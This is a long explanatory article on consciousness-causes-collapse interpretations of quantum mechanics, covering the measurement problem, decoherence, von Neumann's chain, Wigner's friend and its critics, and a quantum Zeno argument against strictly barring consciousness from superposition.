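# Consciousness-causes-collapse interpretations of quantum mechanics and what they imply for machine minds

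## Superposition, collapse and the measurement problem

Consciousness-causes-collapse interpretations of quantum mechanics explain why measurements have single results. Quantum mechanics describes a particle by a state that can combine several values of a property, such as several positions, yet anyone who measures the position finds just one. On these views, the combination collapses to a single value when it reaches a conscious mind. The physicist Eugene Wigner gave the idea its best-known statement in 1961, and most researchers in the foundations of physics now dismiss it. The philosophers Chalmers and McQueen (2021) worked it out in mathematical detail in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, while stressing that they were exploring the view and did not endorse it. If the view is right, a conscious computer would cause collapse just as a conscious human does.

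### One particle and two rules

Take a particle that can be in either of two places, a and b. Physicists write |a⟩ for the state in which it is at a and |b⟩ for the state in which it is at b. Quantum mechanics also allows the state

α|a⟩ + β|b⟩

which is a superposition of the two. The numbers α and β are amplitudes. They can be negative or even complex, and the squares of their sizes add up to one: |α|² + |β|² = 1.

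While nobody measures the particle, its state changes according to the Schrödinger equation, iħ d|ψ⟩/dt = H|ψ⟩, where |ψ⟩ is the state, ħ is a constant of nature and H represents the energy of the system. The change is smooth, deterministic and in principle reversible. It is also linear. If the equation takes |a⟩ to one new state and |b⟩ to another, it takes α|a⟩ + β|b⟩ to the sum of those new states with the same coefficients α and β.

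Measurement follows a different rule, the Born rule, under which the probability of an outcome is the squared size of its amplitude. Someone who looks for the particle finds it at a with probability |α|² and at b with probability |β|². If α is 0.6 and β is 0.8, the chances are 36% and 64%. Immediately afterwards the state is |a⟩ or |b⟩, so looking again at once gives the same answer. The random jump from the superposition to one definite value is called collapse. *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (McKeever and Nazir, 2026) illustrates the Born rule with the Stern–Gerlach experiment, in which a beam of silver atoms passes through an uneven magnetic field and splits into separate parts. Nobody can predict which part the next atom will join, but the proportions over many atoms are stable.

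Krawciw and Crutchfield (2026), in *Analog Explorations of Quantum State Measurement*, give a short proof that collapse cannot be ordinary Schrödinger evolution. Schrödinger evolution is reversible, so different starting states always lead to different final states. But collapse can turn both (|a⟩ + |b⟩)/√2 and (|a⟩ − |b⟩)/√2 into |a⟩, and from |a⟩ alone there is no way to work out which was the starting state.

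Linear evolution cannot produce collapse, even if the missing information has leaked into the surroundings. A position measurement must leave a particle at point a or point b where it is and change only the surroundings. By linearity, it must then turn a particle in a superposition of both places into a superposition of "particle at a, surroundings changed one way" and "particle at b, surroundings changed another way". Both terms remain, and no linear process can remove one of them.

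### Interference, and how decoherence hides it

Interference is the main reason physicists do not settle for the simpler view that the particle is always in one place and we just don't know which.

Suppose a photon, a particle of light, meets a half-silvered mirror that puts it into an equal superposition of two paths, (|a⟩ + |b⟩)/√2. The paths meet again at a second half-silvered mirror, with detectors 1 and 2 beyond it. The second mirror turns |a⟩ into (|1⟩ + |2⟩)/√2 and |b⟩ into (|1⟩ − |2⟩)/√2, where |1⟩ and |2⟩ are the states of a photon heading to detectors 1 and 2. If we block either path, the photons that get through reach the two detectors equally often. So if every photon took only one path, we should expect an even split with both paths open.

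With both paths open, every photon instead arrives at detector 1. The two contributions to detector 2 are +½ and −½, which cancel, while the two contributions to detector 1 add up to one. The two-slit experiment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Role of Decoherence in Quantum Mechanics* (2003) gives as the famous example of interference, works on the same principle.

The cancellation is fragile, though. Suppose that the photon disturbs something along the way, a stray atom say, and leaves it in state |e_a⟩ on path a and |e_b⟩ on path b. The photon and the atom are now entangled, which means that they share a joint state and the photon has no separate state of its own:

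(|a⟩|e_a⟩ + |b⟩|e_b⟩)/√2

The chance that the photon reaches detector 1 becomes ½(1 + s), where s is the overlap between the two atomic states (taken as real for simplicity). If the atom ends up in the same state either way, s is 1 and every photon still reaches detector 1. If the two states are perfectly distinguishable, s is 0 and the split is fifty-fifty, so the interference has disappeared even though nobody has looked at the atom.

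Decoherence is this process on a much larger scale. A pointer or a cat constantly scatters light and air molecules, which carry away information about its position, and the overlap drops to almost zero. *The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2025) puts the typical decoherence time at femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) or less, although some molecules take surprisingly long to decohere.

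Decoherence explains part of the measurement problem, but not collapse. McKeever and Nazir divide the problem into four questions: why results come in familiar terms such as position, why large objects show no interference, why different observers agree, and why there is a single outcome. They credit decoherence with progress on all but the last. The joint state above still contains both terms, however different the two states of the atom may be, but no test on the photon alone can now reveal the superposition. The underlying reason, given in *Quantum Decoherence* (2019), is that decoherence is itself Schrödinger evolution, so the argument from linearity applies to it too.

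This makes it hard to find out where collapse happens. We would see the same fifty-fifty split if the photon had collapsed onto one path. So a definite reading without interference on an ordinary laboratory instrument does not show that the instrument collapsed anything. Chalmers and McQueen point out that such observations fit equally well with a view on which only humans cause collapse, since humans read the instruments and the environment is entangled with them.

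### The measurement problem

A measuring device is made of atoms, so the Schrödinger equation should apply to it as well. Let a pointer start in a "ready" state and swing to M_a if the particle is at a, or to M_b if it is at b. For a particle in a superposition, the equation then gives

(α|a⟩ + β|b⟩)|ready⟩ → α|a⟩|M_a⟩ + β|b⟩|M_b⟩

which is a superposition of two pointer positions. Erwin Schrödinger made the point vivid by linking the particle to the life of a cat, so that the equation yields a superposition of a live cat and a dead one. The collapse rule gives one pointer position, or one healthy or unhealthy cat. We have two rules for the same event and they disagree.

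Textbooks deal with this by saying that the Schrödinger equation holds until a measurement, when collapse happens. Hance and Hossenfelder (2022) complain in *What does it take to solve the measurement problem?* that the theory leaves open what counts as a measurement. It is unclear whether a photographic plate makes one, or whether a single atom does when another atom knocks it aside. *Review and suggested resolution of the problem of Schrodinger's cat* (2017) quotes a late paper by the physicist John Bell, who was so exasperated by the word "measurement" that he wanted it "banned altogether in quantum mechanics".

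Most physicists work without an exact definition of measurement. *A Flea on Schroedinger's Cat* (2012) suggests that they do so because practically every empirical success of quantum mechanics has relied on the "collapse of the wave-packet" since Werner Heisenberg proposed it in 1927. Recognising a measurement when you see one is enough to predict laboratory results, but not to describe what the world is like when nobody is running an experiment. Chalmers and McQueen object that "measurement" is too vague and too human-centred a term to appear in a fundamental law.

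The measurement problem itself does not involve minds. McKeever and Nazir explain that an "observable" in quantum mechanics is any measurable quantity and implies no conscious observer. *Some remarks on the mentalistic reformulation of the measurement problem* (2019) also states that observers play no part in defining the problem. The idea that consciousness causes collapse is one of several proposed solutions.

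The best-known competitors avoid the clash by keeping only one kind of evolution, a point that *Non-Absoluteness, Tracking, and Intersubjectivity in Perspectival Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026) makes about all three of the following:

- **Many worlds.** The Schrödinger equation always holds and collapse never happens, so every outcome occurs, each in its own branch of reality with its own version of the observer.
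- **Hidden variables.** Particles have exact positions all along, and in David Bohm's version a wave that never collapses steers them, so a measurement finds the particle in the one place where it already was.
- **Spontaneous collapse.** Superpositions collapse at random with no need for measurement, so rarely for a lone particle (about once in 300 million years, in the model of Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber) that atoms behave normally, but almost at once for a pointer with its enormous number of particles.

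Chalmers and McQueen adapt the mathematics for their model from continuous spontaneous localization, a later version of spontaneous collapse. Some physicists regard the quantum state as a summary of someone's information rather than a physical thing, so they have much less need to explain collapse as a physical process.

### The consciousness-collapse thesis

"Consciousness" here means subjective experience. As philosophers put it, a bat is conscious if and only if there is "something it is like" to be a bat. Being clever or talkative is a separate matter, and the distinction will be important when we discuss computers. Chalmers and McQueen favour the view that, at any given time, consciousness is either definitely present in a system or definitely absent. The thesis relies on this view, which not everyone accepts.

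The consciousness-collapse thesis is the claim that consciousness, or its physical correlate, brings about collapse. The physical correlate of consciousness is the set of physical states that match a system's conscious states one to one. Chalmers and McQueen illustrate the process with an electron in a superposition of states a and b. When a device that is not conscious measures the electron, the device joins the superposition. When a person looks at the device, her eyes and the early visual areas of her brain join too. The next step would put the physical correlate of her consciousness, and with it her experience, into a superposition of seeing a and seeing b. At that point the electron, the device and her brain all collapse together into definite states, with probabilities given by the Born rule.

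The idea that consciousness causes collapse is attractive because it takes the textbook rule literally and gives "measurement" a meaning that does not look arbitrary. It also ensures that we experience measurements as having definite results, which seems to be the one thing we know for certain about them. And it gives consciousness a role in the physical world, which philosophers have struggled to find. This last attraction is considerably weaker for materialists, who think that experience is a physical process and so already has physical effects.

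The philosopher David Albert has objected that the view is not a genuine physical theory, because its predictions depend on exactly which systems are conscious and the ordinary word "conscious" is far too loose to settle that. Chalmers and McQueen answer that a mathematical theory of consciousness could supply the missing precision, and that different theories of consciousness would then lead to different experimental predictions. This is a reasonable reply, but it means accepting that the thesis predicts very little until someone specifies which systems are conscious.

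The other common complaint, that the view requires dualism (the doctrine that mind and matter are fundamentally distinct), is mistaken. A materialist can identify consciousness with some complicated physical property and say that this property triggers collapse. The drawback is that a basic law of nature would then involve a complicated property, which no familiar law of physics does.

### Penrose and Hameroff's reverse proposal

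Readers often confuse the thesis with a theory by the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, which reverses cause and effect. In *Consciousness and Quantum State Reduction*, Hameroff (2019) contrasts the view that "consciousness collapses the wavefunction" with Penrose's view that "collapse causes consciousness".

Penrose attributes collapse to gravity. Mass curves spacetime, so a mass in a superposition of two places involves a superposition of two curvatures, which he proposes is unstable. It lasts for a time τ ≈ ħ/E_G, where E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass, so a larger E_G means a faster collapse. In this theory, each such collapse, anywhere in the universe, comes with a brief "proto-conscious" experience. Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, argue that microtubules, tiny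 protein tubes inside neurons, coordinate these events in the brain and so produce full conscious moments. The theory is therefore called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR.

*How quantum brain biology can rescue conscious free will* (Hameroff, 2012) estimates that a conscious moment every 25 milliseconds would take about 20 billion tubulins, the proteins that make up microtubules, spread over tens of thousands of neurons. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* (Sergi, Messina and colleagues, 2025) aims to strengthen the theory but acknowledges that nobody has yet proven the brain-wide entanglement of microtubules on which it relies.

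Georgiev and Hameroff disagree about whether consciousness does anything in Orch OR. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* reports Georgiev's argument that consciousness is merely a product of collapses and has no influence. Hameroff thinks it does have influence, because each collapse selects microtubule states that then affect neuron firing.

The two proposals also differ on objects that have nothing to do with brains, such as a completely isolated rock in a superposition of two places. According to Penrose, the rock collapses by itself after a time that depends on its mass and on the distance between the places. If rocks have no experience, the consciousness-collapse thesis implies that the rock stays in superposition until it affects something that has experience.

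## From von Neumann's movable boundary to Wigner's friend

The idea that a superposition might survive all the way to an observer's mind grew out of *Mathematical Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, a 1932 book by the mathematician John von Neumann. Von Neumann showed that physicists can apply the collapse rule at many points between the particle and the observer without changing their predictions. The physicists Fritz London and Edmond Bauer in 1939, and Eugene Wigner in 1961, gave reasons to apply the rule at the observer's consciousness.

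### Von Neumann's chain

Von Neumann divided a measurement into an observed system, a measuring instrument and an "actual observer". Take a particle in the state α|a⟩ + β|b⟩ and an instrument whose pointer moves to M_a or M_b. As we saw, the Schrödinger equation puts the pair into α|a⟩|M_a⟩ + β|b⟩|M_b⟩. Now bring in a second instrument, say a camera, to find out where the pointer is. The camera joins the superposition too:

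α|a⟩|M_a⟩|C_a⟩ + β|b⟩|M_b⟩|C_b⟩

where C_a and C_b are the two possible photographs. Primas and Esfeld (1997), in *A Critical Review of Wigner's Work on the Conceptual Foundations of Quantum Theory*, point out that this procedure only creates a chain of instruments that observe other instruments. We can go on to add the observer's eyes, nerves and brain, and each new link simply adds one more factor to each term. Von Neumann thought that we could follow the chain as far into the observer's body as we liked. To end it, he added collapse as a separate postulate.

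Where von Neumann applied the collapse postulate makes no difference to ordinary predictions. If the particle collapses before the instrument reacts, it is at a with probability |α|², and the pointer, the photograph and what the person sees in the photograph all match its position. If nothing collapses until the person looks, the Born rule gives probability |α|² to the whole term |a⟩|M_a⟩|C_a⟩, so the person again sees M_a with probability |α|². The probabilities are the same and the records agree with one another in both cases, because each link copies the difference between a and b without altering the amplitudes.

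Von Neumann concluded that the boundary between observed and observer is "arbitrary to a very large extent". Chalmers and McQueen find this hard to square with the fact that different locations for collapse have different consequences in principle. To detect the difference, someone would have to test the particle and the pointer together for interference. With α and β both equal to 1/√2, the test would have to distinguish these two joint states:

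(|a⟩|M_a⟩ + |b⟩|M_b⟩)/√2 and (|a⟩|M_a⟩ − |b⟩|M_b⟩)/√2

The result is "plus" every time if nothing has collapsed, but "plus" and "minus" come up equally often if the pair has already collapsed to |a⟩|M_a⟩ or |b⟩|M_b⟩. Decoherence makes the test hopeless for an ordinary pointer, so the boundary is movable in everyday laboratory work, though not for an instrument small and isolated enough to show interference.

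### What von Neumann, London and Bauer said about the mind

Von Neumann's text is more cautious than the claim many writers credit to him, that consciousness causes collapse. He ties collapse to measurement and says that subjective perception is "related" to measurement, but, as Chalmers and McQueen note, he never clearly equates perception with measurement. He also allows us to draw the boundary between the particle and the instrument, which suggests that he was neutral about whether instruments or minds trigger collapse. Prisco, in *Where does von Neumann say that consciousness causes collapse*, read the relevant chapter in German and English. The closest thing he found to the claim was a mention of the observer's "abstract 'ego'" as one possible end of the chain.

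Other passages help to explain why readers attributed the consciousness-collapse thesis to von Neumann. In a translation that appears in the online discussion *What Are the Key Controversies in Quantum Measurement Theory?*, he writes that we learn from experience only that an observer has made a "(subjective) observation", never that a physical quantity has a certain value. The physicist Pascual Jordan, in *Process of Measurement in Quantum Mechanics*, took him to mean that the loss of a superposition is "only a mental process of the observer", who forgets the relations that would let the superposition's parts interfere. But forgetting changes what the observer knows, not the particle, so even on Jordan's reading von Neumann did not hold the thesis.

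London and Bauer were more direct in a short 1939 pamphlet. Once a particle has interacted with an instrument, the particle on its own behaves like a mixture, as though it were at a or at b and nobody knew which. They saw an "essential role played by the consciousness of the observer" in the step from this mixture to one definite state. They added that "without his effective intervention, one would never obtain a new psi function" (the psi function is the quantum state). Primas and Esfeld take this as an unmistakable claim that consciousness selects the outcome, and Okon and Sebastián (2022), in *The Subjective-Objective Collapse Model*, trace the whole idea back to the pamphlet.

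The philosopher Steven French disagrees. In *From a Lost History to a New Future*, he writes that physicists and philosophers long treated the pamphlet as a mere restatement of von Neumann's supposed view. But London had studied phenomenology, the philosophical study of first-person experience, before he became a physicist. In that light, the observer's "intervention" could be the step in which she becomes aware of her own state and takes the result as settled, rather than a physical influence on the particle. The quoted sentences fit either reading. If French is right, the claim that a mind physically changes the quantum state starts with Wigner.

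### Wigner's friend

Wigner made the claim in "Remarks on the Mind-Body Question", an essay in *The Scientist Speculates*, a collection edited by the statistician Irving J. Good. Scholars date the essay to either 1961 or 1962 because the contributions arrived in 1961 and the book appeared the following year (Good, 1962). Later reprints of the essay omit the collection's subtitle, "An anthology of partly-baked ideas" (Mackintosh, 2019).

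In the essay, a friend watches an object that may or may not give off a flash of light. Wigner does not look at the object himself, and asks the friend about it afterwards. His argument runs as follows:

1. If the Schrödinger equation applies to the friend as it does to everything else, the object and the friend end up in the state α|flash⟩|saw a flash⟩ + β|no flash⟩|saw none⟩.
2. When Wigner asks, the friend reports one definite result, with the probabilities that the Born rule gives. So far there is no difficulty, because Wigner could say that his own question brought about the collapse.
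3. Wigner then asks what the friend had seen before the question. The friend replies that he had already seen the flash, or had already seen that there was none.
4. The friend is conscious in the same way as Wigner, so this reply deserves belief. Laussy, in *Wigner61a*, quotes Wigner's remark that to deny a friend's consciousness to this extent is "an unnatural attitude, approaching solipsism". (Solipsism is the view that only one's own mind exists, or at least that one can be sure of nothing else.)
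5. The superposition would mean that the friend had been in a state of "suspended animation" until somebody asked him, which Wigner finds absurd.

Wigner concludes that the superposition had ended before he asked his question, and that the Schrödinger equation must therefore have failed when the friend became aware of the result.

Wigner then replaces the friend with an atom that the flash may or may not excite. He has no doubt that the superposition correctly describes this case, because it has effects that experimenters can observe. He concludes that a conscious being must play a different role in quantum mechanics from an inanimate measuring device. On this view, cameras and particle detectors become part of the superposition, as the atom does.

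Since no linear process can remove a term from a superposition, Wigner proposed that the equations of quantum mechanics become "grossly non-linear if conscious beings enter the picture". He did not write down a non-linear equation. Espagnat writes in *Wigner's Friend* that Wigner preferred a theory of "minimal violation", because there was no material evidence for such phenomena.

The essay also contains a shorter argument, which Wigner found more convincing. The body clearly influences the mind, and we know of no case in which one thing influences another without being influenced in return, so the mind should influence the body. This is only an analogy, and it gives no reason to think the influence takes the form of collapse.

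Wigner could think of two ways to look for evidence for his view: watching infants for signs of awakening consciousness, and searching for phenomena in which consciousness alters the usual laws of physics. He wrote that earlier speculations on the subject had turned out to be wrong or unprovable, and that he "would not be greatly surprised" if his own did too.

### Does the conclusion follow?

Even if we trust the friend completely, his reply only shows that collapse had happened by the time he was aware of the result. It could have happened in his retina, or in a detector before any light reached him. The comparison with the atom shows only that one very small inanimate thing stays in superposition, which leaves open whether larger inanimate things do too. A theory in which large objects collapse spontaneously fits the whole story and gives consciousness no role.

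Wigner himself had once been closer to this position. Primas and Esfeld quote a paper he wrote with Helmut Salecker a few years earlier, which states that a measurement is complete once its result "is recorded by some macroscopic object". Soon after the essay appeared, Jauch (1964) argued in *The Problem of Measurement in Quantum Mechanics* that we can understand both kinds of change in the quantum state without any "ultimate observer".

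The appeal to suspended animation is also weaker than it looks. In 1973 Wigner defended it by saying that "We ourselves never have felt we were in such superpositions". Okon and Sebastián distinguish a perception of a superposition from a superposition of perceptions. In a perception of a superposition, the friend would have one definite experience with an odd content, such as a pointer that appears to be in two places. In a superposition of perceptions, his state would be

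α|sees M_a⟩ + β|sees M_b⟩

and neither term includes an experience of anything odd. The fact that nobody has ever seen a doubled pointer tells us nothing about whether this second kind of state occurs.

The friend's testimony doesn't show whether a collapse occurred either. Suppose we ask him whether he saw one definite result. He says yes if he saw a flash, and also if he saw none. By linearity, a friend in a superposition of those two states also says yes with certainty. So he would give the answer that Wigner relies on even if nothing had collapsed.

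Wigner's argument fails to show that collapse took place if superposed experience is merely hard to imagine. Defenders of many worlds accept the superposition and hold that it contains two versions of the friend, each with an ordinary experience. (Hugh Everett, who originated that interpretation, had written about the same scenario several years before Wigner.) Wigner must also assume that a person's experience is always single and definite. Most people find this obvious in their own case, but the friend's replies cannot establish it.

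The physicists Daniela Frauchiger and Renato Renner, who later built a theorem on Wigner's scenario, think that he also overlooked a simpler explanation. According to Quantum Frontiers' *I know I am but what are you?*, they object that Wigner and his friend may describe the situation differently only because the friend knows the result. Wigner doesn't, so he uses a superposition. The objection is awkward for Wigner because his own essay treats the quantum state as a convenient summary of an observer's past impressions. Anyone who thinks that consciousness physically changes the state has to reject that view of the state.

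### Objections and replies

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and Abner Shimony criticised the view in the early 1960s, and it has had few supporters since. One reason is that it does not fit how scientists describe their work. Geologists date rocks by radioactive decay, which they take to have happened long before anyone measured it. Primas and Esfeld add that computers now record and process most experimental data before anyone looks at them, and that engineers consider a measurement finished before the data reach the computer's memory. They doubt that Wigner's view can accommodate these facts.

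I don't think these examples refute the view, because its defenders can appeal to the movable boundary. If the nuclei in a rock remained in superpositions of "decayed" and "not decayed" until a geologist read her instrument, she would still find the same proportions, as the Born rule predicts. The same goes for the contents of a computer's memory. But defenders of the view have to give up the belief that these events had definite results at the time, and many people will find that unacceptable.

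David Albert complains that "conscious" is too imprecise a word for a physical law. He could mean that nobody knows which systems are conscious. Wigner certainly did not know, and he admitted in 1964 that we know "far too little" about how consciousness works, but better theories and experiments might remedy this ignorance. Albert could also mean that in borderline cases, perhaps an insect or a person under light anaesthesia, there is no fact about whether the system is conscious. This would be more serious, because a law that makes collapse depend on consciousness would then not determine whether collapse occurs in those cases. The thesis avoids this second problem only if Chalmers and McQueen are right that consciousness is always either definitely present or definitely absent.

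Dualism is probably the more common reason for rejecting the view. Chalmers and McQueen quote the philosopher Peter Lewis, who calls non-physical minds that act on matter "mysterious at best". Okon and Sebastián mention a related worry, that such minds would violate the conservation of energy. A materialist version of the thesis, such as Okon and Sebastián's own model, avoids both objections but still needs an unusual law. Ballentine (1971), in *The formalism is not the interpretation*, objected that Wigner in effect changes the laws of atomic physics for the atoms that "happen to make up a human brain". His objection applies whether or not the mind is physical.

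Chalmers and McQueen also think that dualism should be taken more seriously. They mean property dualism, which treats consciousness as a fundamental property, like mass or charge, and doesn't involve a soul. It needs laws that determine which physical states give rise to which experiences, and laws that determine how experiences bring about collapse. They compare the laws that produce experience to Newton's law that a mass produces a gravitational field. The comparison shows that such laws make sense, but Newton could test his law against the orbits of the planets, and nobody has comparable evidence about consciousness.

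Philosophers usually reject property dualism because of the causal closure of physics, the principle that every physical effect has only physical causes. Pain has a physical effect when it makes people pull their hands away from a flame, so under this principle pain must be physical. The main support for causal closure is that standard physics seems to leave no gap for non-physical causes.

Chalmers and McQueen reply that collapse looks like such a gap. They observe that physicists reject the consciousness-collapse thesis because it leads to dualism, while philosophers reject dualism because physics leaves no role for consciousness. Each objection depends on the other, so someone who accepts both dualism and the thesis can answer the physicists that dualism is acceptable and the philosophers that physics leaves a gap for consciousness to fill.

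This is a fair defence, but it offers no positive evidence for either view. The gap exists only if collapse is real and has no physical trigger. Many worlds and Bohm's theory have no collapse, and in spontaneous-collapse theories it happens by chance. The gap is also narrow. The Born rule fixes the probabilities, so triggering collapse would not let a mind choose the result.

### Why Wigner changed his mind

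Wigner had used the friend to argue against solipsism, but his own philosophy kept leading him back to it. He held that the contents of consciousness are the primary reality and that physical objects are constructions we use to connect those contents. In 1964 he wrote that collapse happens when a result enters "my consciousness, since I am the only observer", and added that other people were merely subjects of his observations.

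Primas and Esfeld trace Wigner's growing discomfort through his later papers. In 1973 he expressed a "desire for a less solipsistic theory", and in 1977 he hoped for a deeper physics that "will let us admit that the world really exists". By 1983 he wanted physicists to stop treating observation as a basic concept and to describe all observations, including those of other people and even animals, with the ideas of quantum mechanics, though he conceded that this "runs into difficulties".

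The consciousness-collapse thesis does not itself require solipsism. If the quantum state is physically real and any conscious being can collapse it, the friend's observation settles the result for everyone, including Wigner. The solipsism came from Wigner's belief that physical objects are constructed from experience, and a supporter of the thesis can reject that belief.

Wigner's other, physical reason was that he had been wrong to treat large objects as isolated systems. In 1984 he credited the physicist H. Dieter Zeh, whose 1970 work laid the foundations of decoherence theory, with convincing him of this. An instrument or a friend constantly interacts with air and light, so a state that covers only the object and the friend leaves out their surroundings. Wigner had first expressed doubts on this point in 1978, and in 1983 he concluded that quantum mechanics is "not applicable to the description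 of the detailed behavior of macroscopic bodies". If so, the superposition at the start of his 1961 argument never correctly described the friend.

Decoherence alone does not justify such a strong conclusion. It leaves every term of a superposition in place, so adding the air and light to the description does not remove either version of the friend. Zeh assumed that quantum mechanics applies to everything, whereas Wigner took the same facts as a sign that the theory has limits.

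Wigner later gave up the special role of the mind, but he never gave up collapse itself. In 1986 he still called the collapse postulate "both natural and necessary". Ballentine (2019) reports in *A Meeting with Wigner* that, during a public discussion at a 1987 conference, Wigner distanced himself from the idea that consciousness plays a direct part in measurement. According to Ballentine, Wigner still considered his 1961 reasoning sound, but now regarded its conclusion as absurd and therefore as evidence that quantum mechanics needs revision.

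## Why consciousness cannot be strictly barred from superposition

Wigner found superposed awareness absurd. The simplest law that would fit his intuition is a strict ban, under which collapse happens whenever consciousness is about to enter a superposition. But a property that can never enter a superposition can never change, so under this law a sleeping person could never wake up. Chalmers and McQueen therefore propose a weaker law, under which superposed experiences can occur but are unstable.

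### What collapse acts on

Every collapse theory has to specify which property becomes definite. In the textbook account, it is whichever property is measured, such as position or momentum. In the physicist Henry Stapp's consciousness-based version, collapse gives a definite value to whatever property a person is consciously observing. Stapp attributes the choice of property to a separate process in the observer's mind, which he calls "asking a question of nature" and does not explain further. McQueen and Chalmers (2016), in *Applying mathematical theories of consciousness to quantum collapse theories*, object that if we don't know when this process happens, we don't know when collapse happens either, and the measurement problem remains unsolved.

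If the content of an experience determined what collapses, seeing where a ball is would give the ball a definite location. But an experience of one ball can be caused by several objects or by none, and Chalmers and McQueen point out that it is then unclear what should collapse.

Chalmers and McQueen prefer theories in which the same property becomes definite in every collapse, and other things become definite only through entanglement with it. In a 2015 draft, they illustrate this with an imaginary "m-particle" whose position is always definite. The m-particle sits in one slit of a two-slit experiment and moves if an electron comes through that slit. An ordinary particle would join the electron's superposition, but the m-particle can't, so the pair collapses, with equal probability, to "electron here, m-particle moved" or "electron at the other slit, m-particle still". The electron now has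 a definite position, although no law in this imaginary world is about the positions of electrons. In the consciousness-collapse thesis, the physical correlate of consciousness plays the role of the m-particle.

A property that triggers collapse is called superposition-resistant. Its resistance is absolute if a fundamental law forbids its superpositions, and approximate if they can occur but tend to collapse. Interference experiments rule out some candidates, such as an electron's position, since electrons are often in superpositions of position. Other candidates are too rare. A property that is never present in a laboratory could not explain why measurements there have results.

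Absolute resistance is a form of superselection rule, which forbids superpositions of some specified property. Physicists have used such rules since 1952 for properties that they never find in superposition, such as the difference in charge between a proton and a neutron. In 1998 the physicist David Mermin wondered whether consciousness has "special super selection rules of its own", a remark that the philosopher Barry Loewer quotes in *Consciousness and Quantum Theory*.

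### The quantum Zeno effect

Take an atom with two states, |0⟩ and |1⟩, and a laser that drives it from one to the other at frequency Ω. If the atom starts in |0⟩, the Schrödinger equation puts it after a time t into the state

cos(Ωt/2)|0⟩ − i sin(Ωt/2)|1⟩

By the Born rule, the probability of finding the atom still in |0⟩ at time t is cos²(Ωt/2). When Ωt = π, this probability is zero, so the atom has certainly left |0⟩.

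Now suppose that we check the atom N times at equal intervals during the same period. Every check that finds |0⟩ also collapses the atom back to |0⟩, and the laser has to start again. Each interval lasts t/N, so the atom survives one interval unchanged with probability cos²(Ωt/2N). The chance that it survives all N of them is

cos^(2N)(Ωt/2N)

With Ωt = π this gives:

| Number of checks | Chance of never having changed |
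|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | about 0.78 |
| 100 | about 0.98 |

As N grows, the chance approaches 1. This is the quantum Zeno effect, in which frequent measurement slows or freezes change in the measured property.

The 2015 draft derives the effect for any quantum system, not just an atom and a laser. After a short time t, the chance that the system has left its initial state is roughly (t/τ)², where τ depends on the spread of energies in that state. Because of the square, halving the interval between checks divides the chance of change in each interval by four. There are twice as many checks, so the total chance of change halves. If the chance of change were proportional to the time, checking more often would make no difference.

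Alan Turing first described the quantum Zeno effect, and Baidyanath Misra and George Sudarshan named it in 1977 after Zeno of Elea, who argued that a flying arrow cannot move. Experiments have since confirmed weaker versions. In one, described in *On the foundations of quantum theory* (2018), Patil, Chakram and Vengalattore shone an imaging laser on a gas of atoms and suppressed their tunnelling, the process by which particles cross barriers they lack the energy to climb. That paper describes the effect as an almost direct test of collapse, which is too strong, because Pascazio and Namiki showed in 1994 that a version of it follows from the Schrödinger equation alone.

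The physicist Leslie Ballentine once argued that we can watch a moving car without stopping it, and that this refutes theories in which measurement causes collapse. *The Minimal Modal Interpretation of Quantum Theory* (2014) gives the usual reply that a real measurement is a physical process and takes time. The interval between measurements therefore can't shrink to zero, so nobody observes anything continuously in the strict sense.

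### Why a strict ban would freeze experience

Defenders of a strict ban can't give this reply. Their law excludes every superposition of consciousness at every instant, without needing an instrument or a process that takes time. This has the same effect as a perfect, continuous measurement. Chalmers and McQueen suggest imagining that God continuously measures the property throughout the universe.

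In the mathematics of quantum mechanics, two definite values of a property correspond to two perpendicular directions. The Schrödinger equation turns the state smoothly from one direction towards the other, and every direction in between is a superposition. If a law forbids all of these superpositions, the state cannot turn at all.

Suppose a superselection rule barred any superposition of "asleep" and "awake". As a sleeper began to wake, their brain would enter a superposition with almost all of its amplitude on "asleep". The rule would collapse it immediately, almost certainly back to "asleep", and in the limit of continuous collapse the chance of ever waking would be zero. As Chalmers and McQueen put it, "we could never wake up from a nap". Similarly, anyone who saw blue could never go on to see green. The same kind of rule is harmless for the charge difference between a proton and a neutron,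 because nothing requires that difference to change.

An alarm clock would not wake the sleeper. McQueen and Chalmers explain that an outside influence must also act gradually, so the sleeper would first enter a superposition of having responded to the sound and not having responded. Nearly all the amplitude would be on "not responded" at first, and collapse would keep restoring that state.

Our experiences do change, so this objection to a strict ban is conclusive. It also applies to the picture David Albert sketched, in which the mind "opens its inner eye" and causes collapse whenever the brain enters a superposition of experiences, then closes the eye until the next one. If the eye reacts instantly, it never closes, because a changing brain is always about to enter another such superposition.

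Strictly barring consciousness from superposition would also prevent it from ever arising. If the early universe contained no consciousness, every collapse would return it to a state without consciousness.

In 2002, Loewer raised a different objection, about the early universe. Before there were any conscious beings, the universe would have evolved by the Schrödinger equation alone, so its state would have become a superposition in which some terms contained conscious beings and others did not. If collapse requires consciousness to be definitely present, it is very unlikely ever to happen, because every term would have to contain a conscious being. If instead any superposition that includes consciousness is enough, the first collapse happens too early, as soon as one very improbable term contains even the slightest experience.

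Chalmers and McQueen accept the second option and try to make it less troubling. A theory of consciousness could set conditions that nothing in the early universe met, and most of the first collapses would lead to a state without consciousness anyway. This is a fair answer to Loewer, but it doesn't help with the Zeno problem, in which every collapse has that result.

### Can measurement itself be in superposition?

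Chalmers and McQueen (2022), in *Zeno Goes to Copenhagen*, argue that the problem affects almost every theory in which measurement causes collapse, not only those in which consciousness is the trigger. They ask what happens if a device enters a superposition of measuring a particle's position and leaving the particle alone. The textbook rule doesn't cover this case, because it prescribes collapse for measured particles and no collapse for unmeasured ones. But if such superpositions are impossible, the Zeno effect implies that measurements never begin.

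The problem comes from four claims that cannot all be true:

1. Whether a system is undergoing measurement is itself an observable.
2. This observable cannot enter a superposition.
3. It changes over time.
4. An observable that cannot enter a superposition cannot change.

It is hard to deny that measurements start and stop. It follows mathematically from the two standard rules, Schrödinger evolution and collapse, that a system can't go directly from one definite value of a property to another. We have seen why Schrödinger evolution can't produce such a change. Collapse can't either, because measuring a different property leaves the original value unchanged or puts the system into a superposition of the original property's values.

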